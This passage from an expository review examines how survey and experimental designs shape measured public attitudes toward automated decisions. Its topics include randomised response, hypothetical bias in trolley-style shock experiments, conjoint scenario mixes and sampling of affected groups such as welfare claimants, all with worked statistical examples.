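Frank and colleagues also varied the time allowed. People with five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5% of cases, and people with thirty seconds in 36.5%. The researchers interpreted this as the difference between intuition and deliberation, but their exclusions weaken the comparison. The software did not enforce the time limits, so the researchers removed people in the five-second group who took seven seconds or more and people in the thirty-second group who answered too quickly, about a quarter of the sample in total. The 15-point gap may therefore partly reflect differences between quick and slow deciders, which random assignment would otherwise have balanced.

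### Whether people give the answer that looks good

Participants who say they would die to save five strangers may just want to seem generous. Mayer and colleagues tested this in a fifth experiment, in which 1,380 people imagined being a lone pedestrian in the path of a car with five passengers. The researchers asked 459 of these people directly whether the car should save them by killing the five passengers, and 41.0% said it should.

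The other 921 answered in a way that kept their opinion secret. They saw two statements together, one saying that the car should sacrifice the five passengers and the other about their month of birth. For half of them, this was "I was born in November or December", which is true of about 15.8% of Germans. They reported only whether they agreed with both or neither, or with exactly one. Nobody can tell from this what a particular person thinks, but the researchers can work out the share for the group. If π is the share who would sacrifice the passengers:

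share answering "both or neither" = π × 0.158 + (1 − π) × 0.842

π = (0.842 − share answering "both or neither") ÷ 0.684

For example, if 56.8% answered "both or neither", π would be (0.842 − 0.568) ÷ 0.684 = 0.40. The other half of the group saw a statement about being born between January and October, which reverses the calculation. The two halves gave similar estimates, a sign that people understood the instructions. The combined estimate was 40.1%, almost the same as the estimate from the direct question.

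The method can detect when people answer to look good. In another study, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 94.5% of people said directly that they washed their hands properly, but the indirect estimate was 78.1%. Mayer and colleagues can therefore rule out a large effect of this kind on self-sacrifice. But their two estimates have standard errors of about 2.3 and 2.4 points, so up to 5 or 6% of people could still have hidden a selfish preference. The Moral Machine team suggested that Bigman and Gray's participants may have chosen equality because it sounds good. The experiment cannot test this, because none of its participants judged equal treatment. Secrecy also doesn't correct the answers of people who honestly misjudge what they would do.

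### Sketches, animations and virtual reality

Most crash surveys use text or simple drawings, which may not convey much of the danger. Virtual reality puts participants inside the scene. Mayer and colleagues describe an experiment by Kallioinen and colleagues in which people experienced the same kind of accident as passengers and as pedestrians. People in the pedestrian's place preferred that the car sacrifice the passenger, but participants in both roles favoured saving the greater number. Mayer and colleagues found the same two tendencies with sketches, so neither depends on virtual reality, though seeing a car approach might well make people more protective of themselves.

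In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) compared black-and-white drawings with colour 3D animations. They avoided virtual reality because they wanted participants to judge as outsiders. The 204 participants, mostly students, rated from 1 to 5 how relevant various considerations were to what a car should do. In scenes with little danger, people who saw animations rated preserving the car lower (3.11, against 3.81 with drawings) and physical harm slightly higher (3.77 against 3.58). In dangerous scenes, people who saw animations gave more weight to whether a pedestrian was responsible for the danger (3.55 against 3.12).

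Gros and colleagues conclude that animation makes people more utilitarian, meaning more concerned to minimise harm. The ratings for the car and for physical harm fit this, but blaming pedestrians for the danger does not obviously minimise harm. The animations may simply have looked more dangerous. Half of those who watched them recognised the safe scenes as safe, compared with 60% of those who saw drawings, and people who expect a serious injury will naturally care less about damage to the car.

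The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers studied them about a year apart instead of assigning people at random, and 32 of the 101 people who saw animations had a master's degree, compared with 15 of the 103 who saw drawings. Participants rated considerations and did not choose whom to save, so the study cannot show whether animation would change that choice.

### Background information that moves groups apart

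A scenario also has to omit some details, and these can matter more to some respondents than to others. For *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 716 Americans on Prolific about an algorithm that scores job applicants. An investigation had found that it gave black applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. Before reading this, about half the participants read two paragraphs on the history of racial discrimination in hiring.

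On average, the history made no difference. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome on a scale from −3 to +3, and the overall effect was close to zero. Splitting the sample by race gives a different picture:

| Participants | Without the history | With the history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −1.32 | −1.59 | −0.27 |
| All other groups | −1.56 | −1.17 | +0.39 |

Everyone still considered the algorithm unfair, but the history made participants from minority groups judge it less harshly and seems to have made white participants judge it more harshly. The change among white participants is small enough to be chance on its own, but there is much stronger evidence that the two groups responded differently. Lima and colleagues suggest that reminding people of human prejudice may make an algorithm seem more objective by comparison, even when it discriminates against them. Only 127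 of the 344 people in the second row were black, although the researchers found consistent results with finer categories.

The average effect was close to zero partly because the researchers aimed to recruit equal numbers of white and other participants, so the two groups' opposite changes almost cancelled out. If three-quarters of the sample had been white, the average effect would have been 0.75 × (−0.27) + 0.25 × 0.39 = −0.10. A researcher who looked only at the average might conclude that background information does not matter and leave it out of future scenarios.

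Some participants also read that such algorithms learn from past human decisions, or that they can repeat human biases. Neither explanation changed average ratings of fairness or trust. This may be because the scenario already described a biased algorithm, so the explanations added little.

### Asking about rare errors

People also have to judge error rates that are hard to picture. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,550 Finnish adults about software that checks passenger records for possible terrorists and serious criminals. They combined scenarios with a method for finding the highest false alarm rate people would consider justified. This was 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel, although the consequences for a wrongly flagged passenger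 were the same.

These rates are very high for a system that checks nearly everyone. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that software with 99.9% accuracy, or a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year in the European Union. At 14.7%, the number would be about 73 million. Finns' unusually high trust in their authorities may explain part of the result. The researchers also wonder how well people account for harm to other people's privacy. Respondents might have answered very differently if they had considered the number of innocent people flagged instead of a percentage.

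The answer scale can add to the problem. On a scale from 0 to 100 in whole percentages, the lowest answer above zero is 1%, which here would mean 5 million wrongly flagged passengers a year. A respondent who would tolerate 500,000 but not 5 million cannot give that answer. The range of error rates in the scenarios matters too. Waldman and Martin's imagined programs were wrong in 10% to 50% of cases, so their finding that each extra ten points of error lowers legitimacy by about 11 points cannot be reliably applied to the difference between 0.1% and 1%. Asking about "1 in 1,000 passengers", or offering steps that grow tenfold, would suit rare errors better.

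### The mix of scenarios

Even with good wording, an AMCE depends on the mix of scenarios that people saw, as in the earlier example of the hiring algorithm. Most researchers give every combination of attributes the same chance of appearing. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint studies published in political science journals between 2014 and 2018 did this. The real world seldom has such an even mix. If the effect of an attribute is the same in every kind of scenario, the mix makes no difference. Otherwise, changing the mix changes the AMCE by:

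sum, over every kind of scenario, of (real share − share shown) × effect in that kind

They demonstrated this with an experiment by Ono and Burden (2019) on whether American voters discriminate against women. The 1,583 participants each saw ten pairs of imaginary candidates with 13 randomised attributes and chose one candidate from each pair. In races for Congress, being a woman lowered a candidate's chance of winning a comparison by only 0.09 percentage points, which looks like no discrimination. But the even mix of attributes had produced some very unusual politicians. Two-thirds of the imaginary Republicans supported abortion rights or were neutral on the issue, compared with 3 of the 296 real Republicans in Congress.

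In a simplified example with invented effects, being a woman adds 8 points for a candidate who wants to cut military spending and subtracts 8 points for one who wants a strong defence.

| Mix of candidates | Want to cut military spending | Want a strong defence | Effect of being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 0 |
| Realistic for one party | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 8 = +6.4 |
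| Realistic for the other | 5% | 95% | 0.05 × 8 − 0.95 × 8 = −7.2 |

The voters are the same in all three rows. Using the attributes of real members of Congress, de la Cuesta and colleagues estimated that being a woman helps a Democrat by 5.69 points and hurts a Republican by 1.98. Party accounted for less than a fifth of the difference between the even mix and the Democratic one, and the rest came from many small contributions by other attributes. For presidential candidates, the realistic mixes produced roughly the same estimate as the even one, a penalty of about 2.4 points for women, because the effect of sex hardly depended on the other attributes.

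The researchers produced the estimates for Congress by fitting a statistical model to the original answers and using it to simulate a new experiment with realistic candidates. Adjusting the original answers directly gave a similar effect for Democrats (about 6.2 points) but with much more uncertainty, because the original experiment had included so few realistic candidates. It is therefore better to show people a realistic mix of candidates from the start.

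Surveys about automated decisions have the same weakness. Waldman and Martin found that a human overseer raised legitimacy by about 11 points, but this is an average across programs whose mean error rate was 30%. If people value oversight mainly because the programs make so many mistakes, it would add less legitimacy to a more accurate program. The Moral Machine's effects are averages across accidents in which the car's brakes have failed and it is known in advance exactly who will die.

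Researchers can look up the attributes of members of Congress, but nobody has a comparable list of the dilemmas that self-driving cars will face. When the real mix of cases is unknown, De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend trying several plausible ones. If an effect stays about the same in all of them, the choice of mix matters little. But reweighting works only with the cases and answers that a study included. Researchers cannot reweight the Moral Machine's forced choices to find out how many visitors wanted the car to treat both groups alike.

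## Comparing hypothetical answers with choices that have real consequences

In almost every study described so far, the answers had no consequences for anyone. Psychologists and economists have tested how much this matters by giving some people a choice with real consequences and asking others to imagine the same choice. Their estimates of the difference, known as hypothetical bias, range from undetectable to a factor of eight.

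### What a gap between words and deeds can show

Researchers who survey people about an automated decision may ask for a moral judgement, a prediction of the respondent's own behaviour or a preference about policy. Each kind of answer has to be compared with reality in a different way.

| Question | What it asks for | What to compare the answers with |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right for a bank to let a program set mortgage rates? | A moral judgement | What people think of a real case |
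| Would you apply to that bank? | A prediction | Whether they apply |
| Should the law allow it? | A policy preference | How they vote on such a law |

People who say they would apply and then don't have made a false prediction, but acting against a moral judgement doesn't make the judgement false. A driver can sincerely think that speeding is wrong and still speed when late for work. This gap between judgement and behaviour can even be the reason for a policy preference, as when people support speed limits because they know they would otherwise drive too fast. People's reluctance to buy self-sacrificing cars, which Bodenschatz (2025) discusses in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, is good evidence about future sales but much weaker evidence about which law they would vote for.

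Moral judgements and policy preferences can still suffer from hypothetical bias. Someone who accepts the idea of a program deciding on parole may think differently after meeting a prisoner whom it wrongly kept in jail. Testing for this bias requires comparing judgements of imagined cases with judgements of real ones, rather than with actions.

Predictions can also be accurate for a group as a whole but wrong about individual members. In an invented example, 100 people say whether they would accept an algorithm's decision and later have to make that choice for real.

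| | Accept | Refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would accept | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Said they would refuse | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The survey correctly estimated that 60% of people would accept the decision, but individual answers did not predict behaviour. Of those who said they would accept, 60% did, and so did 60% of those who said they would refuse. The survey is therefore good enough for an official who only wants to know how many appeals to expect, but it doesn't help a researcher learn what sort of person accepts such decisions.

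### A shock for one mouse or for five

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) describes a version staged with mice at Ghent University in Belgium. Each participant saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but participants learned this only afterwards.

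In total, 192 students faced this choice, and another 83 read a description of it and said whether they would press the button. Of those who only read the description, 34% said they would not press it, while 16% of the students who faced the choice did not. With groups of this size, the true gap could plausibly be from about 7 to 29 percentage points.

The researchers also tested whether the students' general moral views predicted their choice. All the students rated ten imagined dilemmas, scoring from 1 to 5 how morally appropriate it would be to harm one person to save several. The researchers reported the link between these scores and the mouse decision as an odds ratio, the number by which the odds of pressing the button are multiplied for each extra point.

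| | Imagined mice | Real mice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 83 | 192 |
| Did not press | 34% | 16% |
| Odds ratio per point | 2.14 | 1.35 |
| 95% interval | 1.1 to 4.3 | 0.7 to 2.7 |

The intervals are calculated from the published test statistics. An odds ratio of 2.14 is substantial. If 66% of people with an average score would press, one extra point raises that share to 81%. When the choice was real, an extra point would have raised the share only from 84% to 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Measures of empathy, moral identity, enjoyment of hard thinking and psychopathic traits did not predict the real choice either.

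The scores predicted how people experienced the decision, even though they didn't clearly predict what people chose. Participants who had been more willing to sacrifice one person in the imagined dilemmas pressed the button sooner (by about 1.4 seconds per point), doubted their choice less and felt less uncomfortable.

The students who imagined the mice were predicting their own behaviour, and as a group they predicted it badly. Answers to the ten dilemmas, however, were judgements about what was morally appropriate, so a weak link with behaviour would not make them mistaken. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people misjudge such situations because they have no experience of them, or that they answer surveys partly to look good.

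The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers filled the real group first and gave the rest the imagined version, instead of assigning everyone at random. The groups' average scores on the ten dilemmas were almost identical (2.99 and 2.97), though, so they probably had similar moral views. Second, the students who imagined the mice answered that question straight after the dilemmas, whereas the others entered the laboratory one or two weeks later. People try to be consistent within a single sitting, which could explain part of the stronger link.

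Some participants also doubted that the shocks were real. When the researchers asked afterwards how certain they had been that no shock would come, the average answer was 55%. By then they had seen that no shock came, so they may have exaggerated their earlier doubts. Only 12 said they had been completely certain, and most had felt very uncomfortable. The results stayed the same when the researchers accounted for these doubts, but many participants had still made their choice thinking the situation might be staged.

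### The dispute over the mouse experiment

*Psychological Science*, which published the experiment, printed four commentaries on it in 2019. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that Bostyn and colleagues had found a significant link in one group but not in the other, and had not tested whether the two links differed. The logarithms of the two odds ratios are 0.76 and 0.30. They differ by 0.46, with a standard error of about 0.50, which is well within the range of chance. Evans and Brandt's own test gave the same answer. They estimated that the data were about 3.5 times as likely if the link was equally strong in both groups as if it was not, but noted that the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

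Plunkett and Greene (2019) questioned how the researchers had scored the dilemmas. Participants had separately rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person and how appropriate it was to refuse. Someone facing a real choice has to weigh these against each other, so Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other. The difference predicted the real decisions somewhat better, with an odds ratio of 1.56, but still narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.077). By their calculation, the data favoured neither the view that the dilemmas predict behaviour nor the view that they don't.

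In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that they had not designed the experiment to compare the two links and that it was too small to do so. They rejected the subtracted score, partly because it assumes that both ratings influence the decision equally. They also stood by their conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. The data cannot really support this conclusion, because only about 30 of the 192 students refused to press the button, too few to show clearly how they differed from the rest. The 18-point gap between imagined and real choices is more secure, and Evans and Brandt accept it.

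Plunkett and Greene also argued that predicting individuals was never the main purpose of trolley dilemmas. Most people approve of diverting the trolley with a switch but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, and psychologists use such contrasts to study how moral thinking works. Optical illusions are similarly useful for studying vision, although they do not measure anyone's eyesight. This is a good defence of the dilemmas in psychology, but it does not help a regulator who wants to know what people will accept.

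Other critics made an argument more relevant to regulators, that few people ever face such dilemmas but everyone judges those who do. Bostyn and Roets replied that similar choices, such as whether to tell a white lie, are more common than this suggests, but they agreed that it is worth knowing how people think about imagined dilemmas even if the answers do not predict behaviour. Members of the public usually judge automated decisions rather than make them. They never decide whether a bank's program should grant a stranger's loan, but they may well have a view on whether the program's decision was fair, and that view can matter politically whatever they would have done themselves.

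Another group of critics had run an experiment with the opposite result. British and Chinese participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead.

| | Would save the five (imagined) | Saved the five (real) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British participants | 91% | 80% | −11 points |
| Chinese participants | 73% | 49% | −24 points |

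Participants deciding about children's meals were less willing to sacrifice one for five when the choice was real, while the Belgian students deciding about mice were more willing. Bostyn and Roets reply that the meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children gained whichever option participants chose, and that the children were on another continent, whereas the mice were in the room and seemed about to suffer. Both differences may matter, and if they do, researchers cannot correct hypothetical answers by a standard amount.

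The size of the change also differed between the two nationalities, who were 18 points apart when they imagined the choice and 31 points apart when it was real. That difference is a problem for the Moral Machine's comparisons between countries, which are accurate only if hypothetical bias is about the same everywhere.

### Painful shocks to people

Bostyn's group later used human volunteers and real shocks. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, a preprint by Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024), 438 participants each met three people with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later version of the preprint, adds a second experiment and brings the total to 794 participants.

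Two weeks earlier, participants had answered a set of traditional dilemmas, including whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout if the bomb would also hit a kindergarten. This time the answers did predict what people did in the laboratory. The later preprint describes the link as moderate, but Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in an essay for general readers, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

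The new result does not contradict the old one. The interval for the real mice ran from 0.7 to 2.7, which is consistent with a moderate link that a small experiment would miss. The change of design may also have helped. Sparing two people at the expense of one is less compelling than sparing five, so participants may have divided more evenly, which would make differences between them easier to predict. The imagined dilemmas and the real choice now both concerned people. Participants also had less reason to suspect a trick, especially after watching the volunteers receive a shock. Because the researchers made all these changes together, it is impossible to tell which mattered.

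After the first shock, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, most of them because they wanted to share the pain out fairly. Bostyn reports that a person's first decision did not predict the second. This is possible even though two-thirds of people repeated their choice, provided one option was much more popular than the other. For example, if 77% of people chose the popular option each time and the two decisions were unrelated, 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% would switch. If people's own recent behaviour predicts so little, an imagined dilemma is unlikely to predict much more.

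The second choice, however, differed from the first in that somebody had already suffered. Most scenario studies leave out this kind of history. They describe a single decision, while a real program may make thousands. People who accept one burden on a group may object when the same group bears the next ten.

Participants gave other reasons that standard dilemmas rarely capture. Some thought a shock was easier to bear with others, and that the person sitting alone was unlucky enough already. Others wanted to leave the outcome to fate.

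The researchers also had some participants walk up to the third volunteer, look at them and press a button on their shoulder to redirect the shock, while others could redirect it from a distance. This made no significant difference to what participants did. In imagined dilemmas, the contrast between pushing a man and pulling a switch is among the best-known findings, and Plunkett and Greene consider this kind of contrast the most informative. An effect that appears reliably in scenarios may therefore be weak or absent in behaviour. But pressing a button on someone's shoulder is much milder than pushing them to their death, so this is only a partial test.

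### When the person deciding stands to gain

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) let people in Cambridge profit from their choice, which none of the participants above could do. Each received £20 and could spend up to £1 in each of 20 rounds to weaken or prevent an electric shock to another person. A random draw would then multiply whatever they had left by up to ten, so they could take home as much as £200. They watched the other person's hand react on a video link that was presented as live but showed recordings of earlier shocks.

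The 20 people who faced this choice kept an average of £12.52. Another 26 people read a short description of it and said they would keep an average of £1.53. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would inflict less harm when the shocks were real.

The two groups answered different questions, so this result is weaker evidence against hypothetical questions than it appears. The real participants made 20 decisions on a sliding scale. The others were asked whether they would spend their £20 to prevent the shocks or keep the money, so they could not choose an intermediate amount such as 40p a round. The published figures suggest that everyone in the hypothetical group gave an all-or-nothing answer. If 2 of the 26 people kept the full £20 and the other 24 kept nothing, the average amount kept would be £1.54 and the standard deviation £5.43. The article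 reports £1.53 and £5.43.

The researchers' second experiment shows how much such details matter. They tried three more imagined versions: a longer written description, a computer task in which people worked through all 20 rounds, and a "near-real" version in which they also met the other person and felt a sample shock. People kept more money in each successive version. In the near-real version, they kept almost exactly as much as in the real one, even though the money and the shocks were still imaginary.

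So most of the gap came from what people knew about the situation and how they could respond, and little or none from knowing that the consequences were imaginary. This is encouraging for scenario studies, since researchers can add detail and offer a more finely graded choice of answers. But only 15 people took part in the near-real version. If their answers varied as much as those in the real version, the true difference between the two versions could still be about £3 in either direction. Researchers using an online survey also cannot introduce respondents to the person they may harm or give them a sample shock.

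### Setting a stranger's pay

Most surveys about automated decisions ask people to judge what should happen to others, and respondents have nothing to gain themselves. Hufe and Weishaar (2025) tested such judgements with much larger stakes in *Just Cheap Talk?* In October and November 2022, they recruited 1,602 American adults from an opt-in panel, with quotas for sex, age, education, employment and region. Respondents saw pairs of people who differed in six details, such as working hours, education and current earnings, and used a slider to divide each pair's total earnings between the two.

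Half the respondents believed that everyone presented to them was imaginary. The others learned that one of the people was real and that one respondent's choice would set that person's earnings for a month. The researchers had hired somebody on a one-month contract that paid at least $500 and at most $5,700. Although they offered $5 for a correct guess, only about 5% of respondents identified the real person, roughly the rate expected from random guessing.

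Knowing about the real person made almost no difference. On the five questions that everyone answered, the share of earnings given to the first person changed by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The spread of answers was also much the same. The researchers repeated the comparisons for 14 groups, such as men, women and people on low incomes. Only two of these 70 comparisons were significant at the 5% threshold, fewer than the three or four expected by chance alone.

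The study could have missed a small effect. On the least precise question, the gap between the two people's earnings was $212 larger in the real version, but the margin of error was about $770 either way. A more serious doubt is whether the real version felt real to respondents. With about 800 people in the group and at least five decisions each, any one decision had at best about a 1 in 4,000 chance of counting. Moving $1,000 from one person to the other would therefore change the real person's expected pay by about 25 cents. Respondents may not have known how many others there were, but they knew that only one person's choice would count. Hufe and Weishaar found that both groups took the same time to answer, which could mean that everyone took the task seriously or that real money did not make people more careful.

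The researchers repeated some questions a week later. The average correlation between a person's two sets of answers was 0.56, and slightly higher among those who knew about the real person. So people's views about pay were fairly stable even with nothing at stake, though their answers were quite noisy.

The result suggests that hypothetical questions can work well when respondents judge fairness between strangers and have nothing to gain. Kern and colleagues' German survey, which asked whether various computer-assisted decisions were fair, is closer to this than to the £20 experiment. But the result came from questions about pay, a familiar subject, and respondents could see exactly what each choice would do. Few people know as much about how a program assesses prisoners or jobseekers, so views on those assessments may change more when people meet a real case.

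### Votes, hiring and donated data

Laboratory experiments cannot show how closely survey answers match the decisions people make in ordinary life. The Swiss citizenship referendums provide one of the best tests. When respondents compared two immigrants side by side, the effects in the survey differed from those in the votes by an average of only 2 percentage points. The other survey designs that Hainmueller and colleagues tried matched the votes less closely. A method's accuracy can therefore depend on whether people see one profile or two, as well as on whether the choice is real.

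The referendums were an unusually favourable case for a match between survey answers and real votes. Voters decided from short written descriptions of people most of them had never met, much as survey respondents do. They had little to gain or lose personally, and the ballot was secret. The researchers also compared recent survey answers with votes from an earlier period, so they had to argue that attitudes had not changed much in between. A change would normally have worsened the match, which makes the close agreement more impressive.

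Respondents and voters penalised or rewarded much the same attributes, but this match in effects does not show that a survey could have predicted what share of applications would succeed.

*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) reviews earlier comparisons of survey answers with behaviour in other fields. The two matched well in research on accepting lower wages, but badly in research on aggressive driving and on employers' willingness to hire black and white former offenders. Employers may not want to admit that they would reject an applicant because of race or a criminal record, or may not realise that they would. Surveys about hiring algorithms may have the same problem, since they often ask about the same kinds of discrimination.

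Kmetty and Stefkovics then compared hypothetical answers with real choices made by the same people. In May 2022, 1,000 members of a Hungarian online panel each read 12 descriptions of imaginary studies that would ask them to donate their social media data. The descriptions varied in the platforms, the type of data, the time required, the payment and whether participants would receive a report. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to take part. About nine months later, the researchers invited the same people to a real study of this kind.

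Of the 769 people who were eligible and still on the panel, 62% accepted the consent form and 21% donated their data. Stated willingness in the survey averaged 5.1 out of 10 for the descriptions with the highest payment. It was higher among people who got further in the real study, but the relationship was only moderate (0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1). The stage people reached accounted for about 8% of the variation in their stated willingness (0.28 squared).

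Many of those who dropped out were probably sincere. Two-thirds of the people who accepted the consent form never finished, and the largest group of dropouts, 24% of the whole sample, gave up while downloading and uploading their files. The real study also did not match any of the descriptions exactly, because it required data from both Facebook and Google and made other platforms optional. A similar gap between what people say and what they do is likely wherever acting takes effort. For example, most people may say in a survey that they would appeal against an automated refusal of benefits, but far fewer may complete the forms.

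Kmetty and Stefkovics's survey also mostly failed to identify who would take part. Stated willingness depended more on people's attitudes, while actual donation depended more on demographic traits. The Swiss study by Hainmueller and colleagues instead tested whether surveys can identify the features of a case that influence decisions, and found that they can. A scenario study might therefore show correctly that human review makes a program more acceptable and still be wrong about which people will agree to use it.

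### Letting a computer decide

The most direct way to compare hypothetical and real choices about algorithms would be to ask people whether they would accept a program's decision, and later let the same people choose between the program and a human, with real consequences. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, came close to this by letting people hand a moral choice to a computer, but they used separate groups for the hypothetical and real decisions.

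Students at a large German university did a tedious task and earned an average of €8.70, about an hour's pay for a student assistant. In the real version, the researchers then put them into groups of four and picked one member of each to decide whose earnings to cancel. The decider could take the money from one person, take it from two others or let the computer choose between these outcomes with equal probability. In the hypothetical version, deciders saw the same options but knew everyone would receive their money.

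| | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Deciders | 52 | 50 |
| Took the money from one person | 55.8% | 48% |
| Let the computer choose at random | 34.6% | 46% |
| Took the money from two people | 9.6% | 6% |

Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that people favour random choice more strongly when the consequences are real, perhaps because they become more emotional and less inclined to calculate. Their data are too weak to support this. The difference of 11 points has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the real effect could be in the opposite direction. They would have needed almost 300 deciders in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. The experiment does show that support for random choice is not confined to surveys, since nearly half of those deciding about other people's money chose it.

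The researchers also asked 72 other students to judge the three options. Half gave the most moral credit to the decider who left the decision to chance, and 46% to the one who took the money from a single person. These judgements were close to what people did in the real version, which suggests that deciders were not simply avoiding responsibility. Deciders also knew from the instructions that they would learn who had lost the money, so they could not avoid knowing the outcome.

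In an online survey of Americans, 30.6% of 389 people wanted a self-driving car to choose at random between killing one pedestrian and killing two. The similar figure among the German students in the hypothetical version (34.6%) makes the survey result more believable, but the stakes in the version with real consequences are so different from those of a car crash that it cannot show what people would want from an actual car. Support for a random choice was higher, at 51.1%, among 372 people who considered a hospital algorithm that had to choose between two patients, one younger and the other more likely to survive, where neither choice would save more people.

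The computer in the laboratory only tossed a coin. People who chose it showed that they were willing to rely on chance, but they might still object to a program that decides between people by weighing their characteristics. The deciders also risked nothing of their own. The 150 students whose earnings were at stake had no say, and Bodenschatz and colleagues leave open whether people accept random choice when they may lose by it. They mention press reports that some patients in Pennsylvania supported a lottery for remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug, even after failing to get it, but describe this evidence as anecdotal.

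## Asking the people whom automated decisions affect

A sample can match a country's population in age, sex and education and still include hardly anyone a particular system makes decisions about. For example, respondents to the German survey of algorithmic fairness judged a program that assesses prisoners, but the panel recruited only from private households, so it could not invite prisoners.

### Twenty claimants in a thousand

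Suppose that 2% of adults claim a certain benefit, and the government plans to let a program assess the claims. A representative sample of 1,000 adults will contain about 20 claimants. For an answer that divides people evenly, the 95% margin of error is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of people)

The margin of error is ±3 points for the whole sample but ±22 points for the 20 claimants. If 10 of them accept the program, the true share among all claimants could be anywhere from 28% to 72%.

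Readers can learn little about claimants from the overall result either. If half of all other adults accept the program, national support is 50% when half of claimants accept it and 49% when none do.

A representative sample would need 25,000 people to include 500 claimants. It is much cheaper to sample claimants separately:

| Sample of 1,000 | Claimants | Others | Margin for claimants | Margin for the difference between the groups |
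|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 20 | 980 | ±22 points | ±22 points |
| Half from each group | 500 | 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |

Results from the second design need reweighting before they can describe the country, and the national estimate is then less precise than one from a representative sample (±4.3 points instead of ±3.1).

Researchers also have to decide who counts as affected. A benefits agency has a list of claimants, but nobody has a list of the pedestrians who cross streets where driverless taxis operate. Some affected groups make up far more than 2% of a population. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) cites an estimate that 37.4% of American children experience a child-welfare investigation by age 18.

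### Benefit claimants and everyone else

The clearest test of whether affected people think differently is to ask them and other people the same questions. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) did this in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, because earlier research had usually studied either the public or the people affected, and little was known about how much the two groups differ.

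In February 2022, 987 Americans on Prolific considered 36 versions of a program that decides benefit claims. The program was one to six weeks faster than public servants, who took eight weeks, but made 5% to 30% more false rejections. For each version, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). The sample matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity, and 20% said they claimed welfare. In September 2022, 1,462 people in the United Kingdom answered similar questions about Universal Credit, a British benefit. The researchers recruited about as many claimants as non-claimants for this survey.

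About half the participants in each country gave their own view. The rest tried to answer as the other group would, and the British ones earned 3p for each guess within 5 points of that group's average.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' acceptance of the program, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
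| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (could be chance) |

A gap of six points on a 100-point scale is modest, but it almost disappears in a national average. Claimants made up 21% of the American sample, so including them lowered the average by about 1.2 points (0.21 × 5.9). At 2% of the population, they would lower it by about 0.1.

In the United States, the gap between claimants and other people was widest, at about 13 points, for programs that were only slightly faster and made few extra errors. This suggests that claimants differ mainly in disliking the program itself, not in worrying more about its errors.

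A conjoint experiment in December 2024 supports the same conclusion. Dong and colleagues asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between pairs of programs. Making a program 50% faster raised the chance of choosing it by 19 points among non-claimants but only 11 points among claimants. Making false rejections 50% more likely lowered the chance by 64 points among non-claimants and 58 points among claimants. So claimants cared much less about speed and slightly less about errors. Careless answers would shrink both effects by about the same proportion, so carelessness alone cannot explain the difference.

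Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants care about something else that non-claimants overlook. The right to appeal to a person does not seem to be the explanation, because preferences did not clearly change when the researchers told some of the British participants that such an appeal was possible.

Scenario surveys commonly ask people to imagine themselves as the applicant, and the guesses help test how well this works. Non-claimants who took the claimants' perspective read "You are applying for a social benefit", as the real claimants did, but their answers were more favourable to the program than the claimants' were, by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 points in the United Kingdom. In the American study, they answered almost exactly as other non-claimants did when the applicant was someone else. Asking people to imagine being claimants is therefore a poor substitute for asking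 claimants. British non-claimants who knew a claimant, had claimed other benefits or expected to claim in future did not clearly guess any better.

Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand claimants. The British figures support this, but the American figures give it little support, because both American groups guessed badly and the claimants' average error could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.5 to 9.2 points.

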